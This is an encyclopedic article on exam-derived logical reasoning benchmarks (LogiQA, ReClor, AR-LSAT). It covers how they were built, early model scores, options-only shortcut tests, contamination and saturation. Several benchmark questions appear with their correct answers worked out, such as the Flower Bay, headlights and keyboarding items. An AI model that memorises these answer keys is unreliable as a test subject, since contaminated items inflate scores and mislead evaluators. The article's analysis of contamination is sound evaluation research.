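# Logical reasoning benchmarks built from exams (LogiQA, ReClor and LSAT tests): training exposure, contamination and saturation

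## How examination questions became tests for language models

LogiQA, ReClor and AR-LSAT are fixed sets of multiple-choice logic questions that researchers use to score language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are exam-derived benchmarks, meaning that researchers copied the questions from examinations that examination boards wrote for people. LogiQA comes from China's civil-service examination. ReClor comes from the GMAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for business schools and law schools. AR-LSAT comes from the logic puzzles that the LSAT contained for decades.

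When the three benchmarks appeared in 2020 and 2021, models did little better than guessing on two of them. By 2025, reasoning models, which developers train (usually by rewarding correct answers) to write out long reasoning before they answer, scored around 86 to 94 per cent. Better reasoning may explain the rise, but the wording of the options can also reveal the answer, and models can be trained on similar questions. The questions and their answers have also been online for years, so they may have been in a model's training data. How much each of these other factors could raise scores depends on what the questions are like and how researchers turned them into datasets.

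### What candidates have to do

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports that about two million people a year take the Chinese civil-service examination, 170,000 take the LSAT and 150,000 take the GMAT. The logic questions in these exams have much the same format. Each has a short passage, averaging between 70 and 100 words, followed by a question and four or five options, one of which is correct.

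*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reprints one of the dataset's questions, about salmon in a river bay called Flower Bay. The passage says that a hydropower dam downstream would keep salmon out of the bay. Salmon swim there only if the trees on the shore have lost their leaves, and if many sea eagles and brown bears gather there, the salmon are migrating. The passage adds that a lot of salmon are in the bay now. The candidate has to pick the option that follows from these statements: (A) the leaves are gone, (B) there are many eagles and bears in the bay, (C) there is a dam downstream, or (D) eagles and bears feed on salmon.

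With S for "salmon are in the bay", L for "the leaves are gone", D for "there is a dam" and E for "eagles and bears have gathered", the rules are D → not S, S → L, and E → S, and the stated fact is S. L follows from S and S → L, so the answer is A. Option C is false, because a dam would mean no salmon and there are salmon. Option B might be true but does not follow, because E → S allows salmon to be in the bay without eagles and bears gathering. Option D is true in reality, but the passage does not mention it. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Liu and colleagues trained on LogiQA, chose C. They attributed the error to the model ignoring the "not".

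The LSAT's argument questions are of a different kind. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adapts one about headlights. Where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always use them have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only in poor visibility. Yet official records show that requiring everyone to use headlights at all times does not reduce the total number of collisions. The test-taker must choose the fact that would best resolve this conflict: (A) one driver in four uses headlights on clear days where they are optional, (B) only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require them, (C) the places with a headlight law often have poor visibility during the day, or (D) such a law is not especially hard to enforce.

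The answer is B. If only careful people choose to switch their lights on, their good record may come from their care rather than the lights. A law requiring everyone to use lights doesn't make anyone more careful, so the number of collisions stays the same and both observations hold. Option A gives the number of such drivers, which doesn't explain the discrepancy. Option D makes it harder to explain, since an enforceable law should have had an effect. Option C is tempting because poor visibility could explain why those places have many collisions, but it doesn't explain why the law failed to reduce them, and one would expect headlights to help more in fog.

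Nothing in the headlights question follows with certainty from the passage. The candidate has to notice that two groups of drivers differ in more than their use of headlights, and can't do that by applying logical rules. Yu and colleagues sort ReClor's test questions into 17 types. The most common are finding the flaw in an argument (11.7 per cent), finding an assumption it needs (11.4) and finding a fact that would weaken it (11.3).

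The third kind of question is the logic game. In an example from *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021), seven directors each serve on one of two committees, five rules restrict who may sit with whom, and the candidate works out which arrangements are possible. Logic games made up 24 of the 101 questions on each LSAT in the period that *AR-LSAT* covers, but the April 2025 LSAT has 50 logical reasoning questions, 27 reading questions and no games. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports results for eight models on the April 2025 test.

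### Why researchers wanted them

By 2019, models scored near the top of most reading tests built for them, but those tests required very little logical reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Sugawara and Aizawa, who found that logical reasoning was needed for none of the questions in MCTest, a set about children's stories, and for only 1.2 per cent of those in SQuAD, a large set about Wikipedia articles.

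Researchers usually built reading tests by paying crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small fees, to write the questions. Yu and colleagues argue that this would not work for logic questions, because writing one takes the same trained reasoning as solving it. They did not test this, but the headlights question makes it easy to believe. Each wrong option has to be wrong for a reason that a careful reader can find, and at least one has to tempt a careless reader. Examination boards pay specialists to write such questions and already had decades of them on file.

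The passages also supply nearly everything a candidate needs to know, which makes wrong answers easier to interpret. A model that fails a chemistry question may lack a fact or may reason badly, whereas one that fails the Flower Bay question has probably reasoned badly. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which introduces a newer set called LogiEval, presents this independence from any subject as a key advantage over the usual benchmarks. The questions do still require some everyday knowledge. Zhong and colleagues found that their program for solving logic games made some mistakes because it lacked such knowledge, for instance that 9:00 a.m. counts as morning.

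Exam questions were also practical to use. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, and people had already taken the exams, so researchers could compare a model's score with theirs.

Using real exam questions gives these datasets their quality, but it also has a drawback. Candidates want to practise, so past papers circulate with their answers on websites and in preparation books, and every one of these datasets was built from already published text.

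### How researchers built the datasets

All three benchmarks follow the machine learning convention of dividing questions into a training split, a validation split for tuning the model's settings and a test split for the final score. The test split is useful only if the model has not trained on it.

ReClor came first, in February 2020. Yu and colleagues collected 6,138 questions from open websites and books; 91 per cent are from actual GMAT and LSAT papers and the rest from practice examinations. To stay within the fair-use exception in American copyright law, the team shuffled each question's five options, deleted one wrong option at random, and limited the dataset to non-commercial research. The deletion raises the expected score from pure guessing from 20 to 25 per cent, and it must sometimes have removed the most tempting wrong answer, so ReClor percentages are not comparable with LSAT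 results. The training, validation and test splits contain 4,638, 500 and 1,000 questions. EvalAI, a public evaluation server, holds the test answers and scores the choices that researchers submit from their models. This stops people from tuning a model against the answer file, but it does less against a model trained on the web at large, because the source websites and books are still available and contain the answers.

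For LogiQA, which followed in July 2020, Liu and colleagues downloaded 13,918 questions with answers from the official website of the civil-service examination. They removed duplicates and any questions that did not have exactly four options, contained images or tables, or depended on underlining or on sorting numbered sentences. That left 8,678, or 62 per cent. Five professional English speakers translated these by hand, and three proofreaders returned any translations they found inadequate. The team also released the Chinese originals, which had been online before the dataset existed and could have entered a model's training data through an ordinary web crawl. The English wording was new in 2020, so it could have entered only through the dataset or something copied from it.

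Papers on LogiQA give two sizes for its test split. Liu and colleagues describe a random 80/10/10 division of 8,678 questions, with 867 in the test split. Ecosyste.ms' *LogiQA* entry, a copy of the notes that accompany the released files, lists 7,376 training, 651 validation and 651 test questions. These also add up to 8,678, so the same dataset was divided differently. Later work uses the released files, so almost every LogiQA score after 2020 is based on 651 questions. Strictly speaking, the first published scores and the later ones therefore come from different tests. This hardly matters for a rise of fifty points, but it matters more for small gaps, because a score near 90 per cent on 651 questions has a sampling margin of a little over two points either way.

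The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists 15,937 questions for LogiQA, which is a count for version 2.0, not the 2020 set. It lists 2,064 for AR-LSAT, which looks like 2,046 with two digits swapped.

AR-LSAT dates from April 2021. Zhong and colleagues took the logic games from nearly 90 LSATs held between 1991 and 2016 and kept the 2,046 questions with five options. By their count, 42.5 per cent belong to games about putting people or things in order, 39 per cent to games about sorting them into groups, and 19 per cent to games about assigning them characteristics such as work days. The data are on a public code-sharing site, split into 1,585 training, 231 development and 230 test questions. With only 230 test questions, each is worth 0.4 of a percentage point, and a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of more than six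 points either way. *From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2021) extended the work to all three kinds of LSAT question by adding logical reasoning and reading comprehension, and used a system that combined a trained language model with explicit symbolic steps.

*LogiQA2.0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the fourth dataset, revises LogiQA and adds newly released examination questions and practice questions from various sources. Speechocean, a data-annotation company, retranslated the whole set between October and December 2021, which took its staff 667 hours. Three workers then answered each translated question, and the translators redid any question on which at least two of them disagreed with the official answer. This is a sensible check on translation, but it assumes the official answer is correct, so it cannot catch a mistake in the answer key unless somebody goes back to the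 Chinese. The revision also includes a second task, in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Its licence permits non-commercial sharing and adaptation, with credit and under the same terms.

According to the notes on version 2.0, about 20 Chinese provinces hold the examination each year and the papers are publicly available online afterwards, so new questions are steadily written and published. The notes also show that the original description of LogiQA, as a test of deduction, had become too narrow. Their sample question, about medieval Arab philosophers and poets, calls for the option that would best support an argument, which is the same kind of task as the headlights question.

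### The first scores

In 2020, researchers tested models on these benchmarks by a method that has since gone out of use. They started with a model such as RoBERTa, which had already learned from a large body of general text, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of one kind of task, in this case the benchmark's own training split. For each option, the program joined the passage, the question and that option into a single text, and the model gave the text a score. The option with the highest score was the model's answer, and the model wrote out no reasoning.

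| Benchmark | Published | Guessing | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the training split | Best system in the original paper | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReClor | February 2020 | 25 | 55.6 | 65.1 | 63.0 |
| LogiQA | July 2020 | 25 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 86.0 |
| AR-LSAT | April 2021 | 20 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 59.7 |

All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly, and the human ones come from small groups of students. ReClor looks by far the easiest for a machine. Part of the difference is due to model size, since the ReClor figure is for the large RoBERTa and the LogiQA figure is for the smaller one, but the smaller one still scored 48.5 on ReClor. The model that scored 65.1 was a large RoBERTa that Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned on RACE, a much bigger set of English reading examinations for Chinese schoolchildren. It already beat the graduate students in the paper that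 introduced ReClor, but only because of questions that models could often answer from the options alone.

Liu and colleagues broke down RoBERTa's average score on LogiQA by type of reasoning. It got 55 per cent on questions about whether a thing belongs to a category. On each of the other four types, which involve "if", "only if", "or" and "and", it got between 17 and 23 per cent, worse than guessing. On logic games RoBERTa was within about three points of guessing, on a test too small to tell the difference. The 30.9 for logic games is the score of the Analytical Reasoning Machine, the program whose mistakes came up earlier. It translates the rules of a game into logical functions and searches for arrangements that satisfy them all.

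### From single datasets to general suites

For about two years, specialists used these tests by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and reporting its result on the same dataset. Then developers began releasing general models that could attempt a question without special training, and researchers assembled suites of many tests to compare these models.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, November 2022) used the LSAT logic games to test logical reasoning. Each prompt contained five example questions followed by a new one for the model to answer. In April 2023, Microsoft released AGIEval, a suite of 8,062 examination questions in 20 tasks. It includes the 651 test questions of LogiQA in English and again in Chinese, the 230 test questions of AR-LSAT, 510 LSAT argument questions and 260 LSAT reading questions. Not counting the reading questions, logic questions from these sources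 make up a quarter of the suite.

The change made scores harder to interpret. Researchers had chosen the logic questions used to fine-tune RoBERTa, so everybody knew which ones it had been trained on. But only the developer of a general model could know what its training data contained, and there was so much text that even the developer might not.

One AGIEval result should also have raised doubts about testing models with human examinations. Zhong and colleagues put average human performance at 86 per cent on English LogiQA and 56 per cent on the LSAT. Without worked examples, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 49.3 per cent on English LogiQA and 80.6 per cent on the LSAT argument questions. The human figures come from different methods and are not exactly comparable, but people scored much higher on LogiQA than on the LSAT, while GPT-4 scored much lower. These results are hard to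 reconcile with the claim in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* that questions from such examinations distinguish between models as well as they distinguish between people.

Several things could explain the reversal, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which. The English version of LogiQA is a translation, and GPT-4 did better on the Chinese original (58.8). The model may have read some of the decades of English-language preparation material for the LSAT. The two sets may also draw on different skills.

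After AGIEval, the questions spread mostly as part of test suites. The leaderboard in the *AGIEval* repository lists scores for model families from 2023 or 2024 (Llama 3, Mixtral, Gemma, Phi-3, Qwen and InternLM2) and for GPT-4o, from May 2024. GPT-4o leads the English part with 71.4 per cent, just ahead of the largest Llama 3 at 69.9. Four of the seven English multiple-choice tasks come from LogiQA and the LSAT, so an English AGIEval score largely reflects these old questions, even when the developer reporting it does not name them. Version 1.1 of the suite added Chinese college-entrance questions from 2023 but left the English tasks unchanged.

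Ready-made software has made these tests even easier to run. EvalScope, a package for running benchmarks on models, offers LogiQA as a standard task with the 651 test questions, and also includes AGIEval with its LogiQA and LSAT parts. Researchers still build new benchmarks from exams. LogiEval, from May 2025, again draws on the Chinese civil-service examination, the LSAT and the GMAT, and adds Indian banking and management examinations and several aptitude tests.

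### Exposure, contamination and saturation

Training exposure is any contact with a benchmark's questions, or with questions of the same kind, during training. Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages that include a forum where LSAT candidates discuss why B is the right answer to a question about headlights. The model has then had training exposure to ReClor, even if neither the developer nor the candidates know that ReClor exists.

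Test contamination is the narrower case in which the test questions, or near copies of them, were in the training data. It can happen without any misconduct. One part of AGIEval uses JEC-QA, a set of questions from the Chinese lawyers' examination. Because JEC-QA's makers kept its test split private, Zhong and colleagues used the first 1,000 questions of its training split as the test. Any model that had been trained on that split, as JEC-QA's makers intended, was therefore contaminated for AGIEval.

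Task exposure means that a model has trained on other questions of the same kind but not on the test questions. It is like working through past papers, whereas contamination is closer to getting hold of the paper the night before. When fine-tuned only on RACE, a set of reading examinations for schoolchildren, RoBERTa scored 26.9 per cent on LogiQA's test split, barely above guessing. When fine-tuned on LogiQA's own training split, it scored 35.3 per cent. People dispute whether the extra eight points or so from training on the right kind of question reflect better reasoning or familiarity with the format. Most people would not hold either against a human candidate, but models are hard to compare when one has had this training and another has not, and nobody outside the companies knows which.

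A benchmark reaches saturation when strong models score so high, or so close together, that it no longer separates them. The LSAT now shows this. GPT-3.5 scored 149, better than about 40 per cent of candidates, and GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88 per cent; the top score is 180. Ku then gave the April 2025 test to six large reasoning models and two small ones. The large models answered between 92 and 100 per cent of the 77 questions correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each made one mistake and Kimi K2 Thinking made none, a difference too small to rank the four. Ku chose that test because the training data of all eight models ended before its release, so contamination with its questions is not a plausible explanation of the scores. Task exposure remains a plausible explanation because earlier LSATs had been in circulation for decades.

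## Answering from the options alone

If examiners word right answers differently from wrong ones, a model trained on a few thousand exam questions can learn the difference and score above chance on new questions without using the passage. Researchers check for this with an options-only test, in which the model sees the answer options but not the passage or the question. With four options, a model that learns nothing from the wording should score about 25 per cent.

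A ReClor question about the "whole-language" method of teaching children to read shows a pattern that can be learned from the options alone. The question asks which option follows from a passage. The options are that (A) the method always succeeds in teaching children that speech is made of separate sounds, (B) some children taught this way are not prevented from learning how letters stand for sounds, (C) the method teaches many children how letters stand for sounds, and (D) any child who learns this from the method becomes able to read. The answer is B. Somebody who had not seen the passage might still pick B because it claims the least, and a weak claim follows from more passages than a strong one. Picking the weakest claim would fail on questions that ask for an assumption strong enough to prove a conclusion.

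Yu and colleagues looked for simpler cues in ReClor's training split. Options containing "motive" were right 65 per cent of the time and those containing "thereby" 56 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of all options. Right options were also, on average, about 6 per cent longer than wrong ones. These cues are of limited use. The ten most predictive words they list occur only 235 times in more than 18,500 options, and some probably made the list by chance. fastText, a simple program that classifies a text mainly by which words it contains, scored only 30.8 per cent on the test split, even when given the passages. Language models used the options much more effectively.

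### ReClor's EASY and HARD questions

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) on the training split with the passages and questions removed. Each model scored every option separately, as described earlier. The team trained each model four times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They tested all twenty trained versions on the 1,000 test questions. A question went into the EASY subset if at least one of the five models got it right in all four of its runs. The other questions formed the HARD subset.

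The four runs were meant to keep out lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random has a 0.25⁴, or 0.39 per cent, chance of getting a question right all four times. That is about 4 questions in 1,000 for each model, and about 20 for all five together. The actual counts ranged from 200 for RoBERTa to 245 for GPT-2, and 440 questions went into EASY from the five models together.

The comparison with 4 questions is misleading, however, because the runs of one model are not independent. They start from the same pretrained network and use the same training questions, so they tend to favor the same kinds of options. A model that had learned nothing useful but always favored options that mention money would give the same answers in every run. It would be right on about 250 questions by chance, and all 250 would go into EASY, which is more than any of the five real models contributed.

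The models' average accuracy, between 41.7 and 43.2 per cent, is better evidence that the options give answers away. On 1,000 questions, guessing would rarely score more than three percentage points above or below 25 per cent. The models also tended to solve the same questions. Their separate counts add up to 1,142, so on average between two and three models solved each EASY question. If the five models' successes had been unrelated, together they would have covered about 730 questions instead of the 440 in the EASY set.

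Removing the EASY questions lowers the scores of options-only models on HARD. If a model always chooses options that mention money and gets 250 questions right by luck, removing those questions leaves only ones it gets wrong. Real models are less consistent, but the selection pushes their scores in the same direction. Yu and colleagues also trained the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the options alone, and these scored 42.4 to 43.2 per cent overall but only 21.3 to 24.6 per cent on HARD. HARD contains a disproportionate share of questions whose wording points to a wrong option, so the preferences that help a model on EASY lower its score on HARD.

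| Who answered, and from what | All 1,000 questions | EASY (440) | HARD (560) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large RoBERTa, options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| Large RoBERTa, question and options | 45.8 | 72.0 | 25.2 |
| Large RoBERTa, passage, question and options | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| Graduate students, everything (100 questions) | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Adding the question helped RoBERTa very little, probably because the same few questions recur ("which of these most strengthens the argument?"). Adding the passage helped much more, mainly on HARD. RoBERTa scored 30.6 points above guessing when it had the passage, question and options, and the options alone were enough for 18.2 of those points, or about three-fifths.

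Yu and colleagues concluded that such models exploit biases well but are far from real logical reasoning. The second claim is a little harsh, because adding the passage and question raised RoBERTa's score by 17.5 points on HARD, where the wording of the options tends to mislead. The model was therefore using the passage and question, even if only to match passage and option roughly. Later fine-tuned systems closed the gap on HARD.

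The students' scores correspond to 39 right out of 58 on HARD and 24 out of 42 on EASY. With so few questions, this ten-point gap could be luck, but there is no sign that people find the EASY questions easier.

Most of these cues seem to be particular to this kind of exam. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, fine-tuned ELECTRA, another model of that generation, on questions and options without passages. After training on ReClor, it scored 51.8 per cent on ReClor's validation split, compared with 69.8 per cent when it had the passages. After training on school reading exams instead, it scored 34.8 per cent on the same ReClor questions, again without passages. Some of the cues are therefore common to different exams, but most of the advantage came from task exposure, because the model had to learn most of the cues from ReClor's own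 training split.

### The same check on LogiQA

Liu and colleagues tested the smaller RoBERTa on LogiQA questions with parts removed. Without the passage, its accuracy fell from 35.31 per cent to 28.92. They concluded that the bias in LogiQA is weak, partly because RoBERTa's score had fallen by comparable amounts on two sets of commonsense questions. But the strength of the bias depends on how far above guessing the model remains, not on how far its score falls. On one of the commonsense sets, COSMOS, it still scored 55.9 per cent without the passage, which indicates a strong bias.

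From the options alone, RoBERTa scored less than four points above guessing on LogiQA, so Liu and colleagues were right by that measure. It scored 41.7 per cent on ReClor, after training on fewer questions.

RoBERTa scored only 35 per cent on complete LogiQA questions, ten points above guessing, but this does not mean it was too weak to find cues in the options. A model trained on complete questions can also learn from the wording of the options, so if LogiQA's options had helped RoBERTa as much as ReClor's did, it should have scored well above 35 per cent. The same argument applies to the logic games in AR-LSAT, where RoBERTa barely beat guessing.

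An options-only test cannot detect shortcuts that involve the passage. Liu and colleagues tested one such shortcut, choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage, and found that it was right 28.37 per cent of the time. RoBERTa chose that option for 32 per cent of the questions, so it had only a slight bias towards matching words.

### What newer models get from the options

All these results come from models that scored one option at a time. Today's general models receive all the options together and can compare them, and they have far more world knowledge. Options-only tests of these models mostly show larger effects, though on other benchmarks.

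In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on answer options alone. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark that draws on human examinations in 57 subjects, against 25 for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a version in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, Qwen3-4B scored 41 per cent against 10 for guessing. The correct answer thus seems harder to guess from options written by examiners than from options written by a model. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro's options, so training on similar questions again accounted for much of the advantage.

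Ovcharov (*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, 2026) applied a procedure much like the one behind EASY and HARD to 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered each question eight times from the options alone, with the options shuffled each time, and was right 38.3 per cent of the time. Ovcharov removed the questions Haiku got right five or more times, along with a handful that had too few readable answers. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4 per cent, below chance for the same reason as the models on HARD. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, still scored 51.5 per cent on these questions from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3 per cent.

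Some models in this experiment scored above 25 per cent because they favoured an option position that was correct more than a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B reached 29.2 per cent by answering A 92 per cent of the time, and A happened to be correct for 29 per cent of the questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's position preferences alone would have produced. Of the 18 models other than Haiku, four still had a clear advantage, from 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 26.5 for GPT-5.6. The rest were within about three points of zero.

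The questions had been online since July 2024, so the stronger models might have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one of the wrong options and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6 per cent of cases, which suggests some exposure. But it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone, so memorization does not seem to explain its score.

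This means that ReClor's HARD label is out of date. Yu and colleagues removed the questions that 2019 models could answer from the options alone, but a current model may find cues in the rest. It is hard to estimate how many of them have such cues from Ovcharov's results, because Ovcharov's questions test knowledge of the law. A model that knows Ukrainian law can recognise an option that states it correctly. The options in a logic question are mostly claims about an invented situation, and the one that is true in real life can be wrong, as in the Flower Bay question.

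How well a model can answer from the options alone also depends on their format. GPT-5.6 scored only 22.8 per cent this way on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, because the options just refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". Options in ReClor and LogiQA mostly contain claims of their own, so these benchmarks lack this protection.

### Guessing the missing question

Answering from the options alone can also take some reasoning. In the headlights question, all four options are about drivers who use headlights in the daytime or laws that require it. A reader could guess that the passage contains something puzzling about the safety of headlights, then notice that the option about careful drivers would explain it. That is close to the reasoning the question is meant to test.

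In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) asked models to infer the missing question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 wrote a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the right option. In 42 per cent of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also read the written reasoning of three models and picked out the cases where a model tried to guess the missing question. The guess matched the original question in 83 per cent of these cases when the model's answer was right, and in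 9 per cent when it was wrong. This large difference is what one would expect if the models worked out the question before answering. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

This defence does not apply to the models of 2020, which scored each option separately and so could not use what the options have in common. Some of their advantage may come from detecting that an option is the kind that answers a "find the flaw" question, but the rest has to come from how right answers are usually worded.

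Success on an options-only test also does not prove that a model relies on the options alone when it can read the whole question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built 820 commonsense questions to expose this reliance and found none in the 12 models they tested. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 benchmarks in *BenchMarker*. They flagged a question as having a shortcut if models could answer it from the options alone while wrongly guessing what the question was. They flagged 12 per cent of MMLU. When ten models saw the complete questions, they averaged 76 per cent on the flagged ones and 80 per cent on the others, so the shortcuts were not raising their scores.

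The cues of 2020 could also account for only part of a high score on ReClor. A model that got every EASY question right from those cues and guessed on the HARD ones would score 58 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, it would have to get at least 82 per cent of the HARD questions right. Newer models may find some cues in the HARD questions too, but even on the judges' examination, where GPT-5.6 got about half the answers right from the options alone, it reached 96 per cent only when it also had the questions.

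## Training on the published practice questions

By 2022 the best fine-tuned models scored 78 per cent on ReClor, about 20 points more than a 2020 model could have scored by using cues in the answer options and guessing. All of them were trained on ReClor's training split, many after training on other material. Researchers published what they trained these models on, so for this period it is possible to estimate roughly how much each kind of training added to the scores.

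### How an option scorer works

Nearly all of these systems were option scorers, fine-tuned models that score each answer option separately and pick the highest-scoring one. *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design. For each option, the program joins the passage, question and option into one text, with a special marker at the start and others dividing it into parts. The language model converts each word and marker into a list of numbers. A final layer reduces the opening marker's list, which serves as a summary of the whole text, to a single score.

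A function called softmax then turns the four scores, s₁ to s₄, into probabilities that add up to one:

p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄), and likewise for the other three.

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right option. If the model scores the four options 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. The loss is then 0.49 if the first option is right and 2.49 if the third is right. A model that scores all four options equally has a loss of 1.39. After each batch of questions, the training program changes the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Wang and colleagues used batches of eight and went through ReClor's training split ten times, so the weights changed about 5,800 times.

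An option's score depends only on the passage, the question and the option's own text. Moving the right option from B to D therefore changes none of the four scores, and the program picks the same option under its new letter. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, confirmed this with an option scorer called MERIt, which scored 79.6 per cent on ReClor's validation split both before and after they shuffled the options. Another system, LReasoner, fell from 73.2 to 71.0 per cent. The scoring step can't cause such a drop, so it must come from the processing around that step or from how the team ran the test.

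An option scorer therefore can't memorize that the answer to a question is B. It can still memorize the wording of the right option, and shuffling the options doesn't reveal this. Many ReClor questions ask which option "most" helps or weakens an argument, but the model has to score each option without seeing the others. It also can't tell whether "none of the other options is correct" is true, which matters for the altered questions that Bao and colleagues wrote.

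### School exams as practice

The first big gain on ReClor came from training on questions that involve little logic. RACE, a set of school reading exams, has 97,687 questions, 21 times as many as ReClor's training split. In a sample of 500 RACE questions, about 70 per cent needed only word matching, recognising a paraphrase or reasoning within a single sentence. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the large RoBERTa on RACE before ReClor, its ReClor score rose from 55.6 to 65.1 per cent. The large XLNet rose from 56.0 to 62.4 per cent and the large BERT from 49.8 to 54.5 per cent.

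About eight of the 9.5 points RoBERTa gained came from the HARD questions, where the usual wording of right answers tends to mislead, so the gain did not come from learning more cues. XLNet improved noticeably on questions about an argument's main conclusion or the claim the passage best supports. Yu and colleagues point out that these need less logic than most and that RACE may contain similar ones. It seems that the models mostly learned from RACE how to read a passage with a question in mind, and that ReClor's 4,638 training questions had been too few to teach them this.

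A result from the LSAT fits that interpretation. In *From LSAT*, Wang and colleagues trained ALBERT, a model of the same generation as RoBERTa, on RACE before fine-tuning it on the LSAT's reading comprehension questions. Its score on those questions rose from 48.7 to 67.7 per cent, twice the gain that RoBERTa made on ReClor.

### Teaching a model the contrapositive

Wang, Zhong and colleagues built LReasoner to try to add the logic that reading practice leaves out. In their example, a ReClor question, the passage says that people with no keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and that people who can't use a computer can't write their essays with a word processor. The correct option says that anyone who can write essays with a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills.

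If K stands for "has keyboarding skills", C for "can use a computer" and W for "can write essays with a word processor", the passage states not K → not C and not C → not W. The right option is W → K, which appears nowhere in the passage. Deriving it requires the contrapositive, which swaps the two halves of an if-then statement and negates both without changing whether the statement is true. So not K → not C becomes C → K, and not C → not W becomes W → C, which together give W → K. One wrong option swaps the halves without negating them (not W → not K), and another negates them without swapping (K → W). These two options and the right one use nearly the same words, so matching vocabulary gives a model little help in choosing between them.

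LReasoner carries out this derivation with hand-written rules. It looks for words such as "if", "unless", "not" and "unable", extracts the if-then statements, and derives new ones by contraposition and chaining. It then uses a template to turn the derived statements into English and adds at most two of them to the text for each option. The system also uses the extracted statements to make extra training examples (data augmentation). It alters a passage by deleting, reversing or negating one of its if-then statements, and trains the model to score the right answer higher with the original passage than with the altered one.

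The added statements raised RoBERTa's score on ReClor from 55.6 to 58.3 per cent, the damaged passages raised it to 61.0, and the two together raised it to 62.4. As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced the logically damaged passages with unrelated passages from other questions, and the model reached 58.2. It reached 58.9 with passages that had lost a random sentence. So about half of the gain from damaged passages came from making the model check that the passage and the answer belong together, which doesn't require logic.

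The rules also found only 49 per cent of the if-then statements in 50 LSAT questions that the team checked by hand for *From LSAT*. Many exam questions contain no chain of such statements to complete. With ALBERT as the underlying model, LReasoner improved on questions about what follows from a passage (from 43.8 to 54.3 per cent) but got worse on questions that ask for a fact to weaken an argument (from 64.6 to 59.3).

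### Passing the graduate students

The ALBERT version of LReasoner scored 70.7 per cent on ReClor's test split, compared with 66.5 for ALBERT alone and 63.0 for the graduate students. An ensemble of several models scored higher and was the first system to beat the students on both EASY and HARD questions. Microsoft, where part of the team worked, announced a leaderboard score of 76.1, nine points ahead of the next entry, and said LReasoner had "significantly exceeded human performance".

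The human score is weak support for that claim, because it comes from ten students who answered ten questions each. With 100 answers, its margin of error is more than nine points either way. On the HARD questions, LReasoner led the students by 67.5 to 67.2. The students' score was also not a demanding standard, since RoBERTa had already passed it in 2020 with RACE as its only extra training data.

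Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *MERIt*, instead drew practice material from Wikipedia. If one sentence in an article links A to B and another links B to C, their program treats a third sentence that mentions both A and C as following from the first two. To make a wrong answer, it puts the names A and C into an unrelated sentence. The team trains the model to tell the third sentence from the altered one before giving it any exam questions. The third sentence often doesn't follow from the first two, and the team assumes only that it is consistent with them. Because the third sentence states a real fact, a model could pick it from general knowledge, so the program replaces some names at random to make both versions untrue.

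MERIt raised RoBERTa's score on ReClor from 55.6 to 59.6 per cent, or to 61.6 with a refinement to how the question is given to the model. These are averages over five training runs. When Jiao and colleagues trained LReasoner five times, it averaged 58.3, about four points below its published 62.4, which they treat as the score of a best run. A team can gain a few points by luck if it submits several runs to a leaderboard and reports the highest, and many methods published in these years improved on earlier ones by no more than that.

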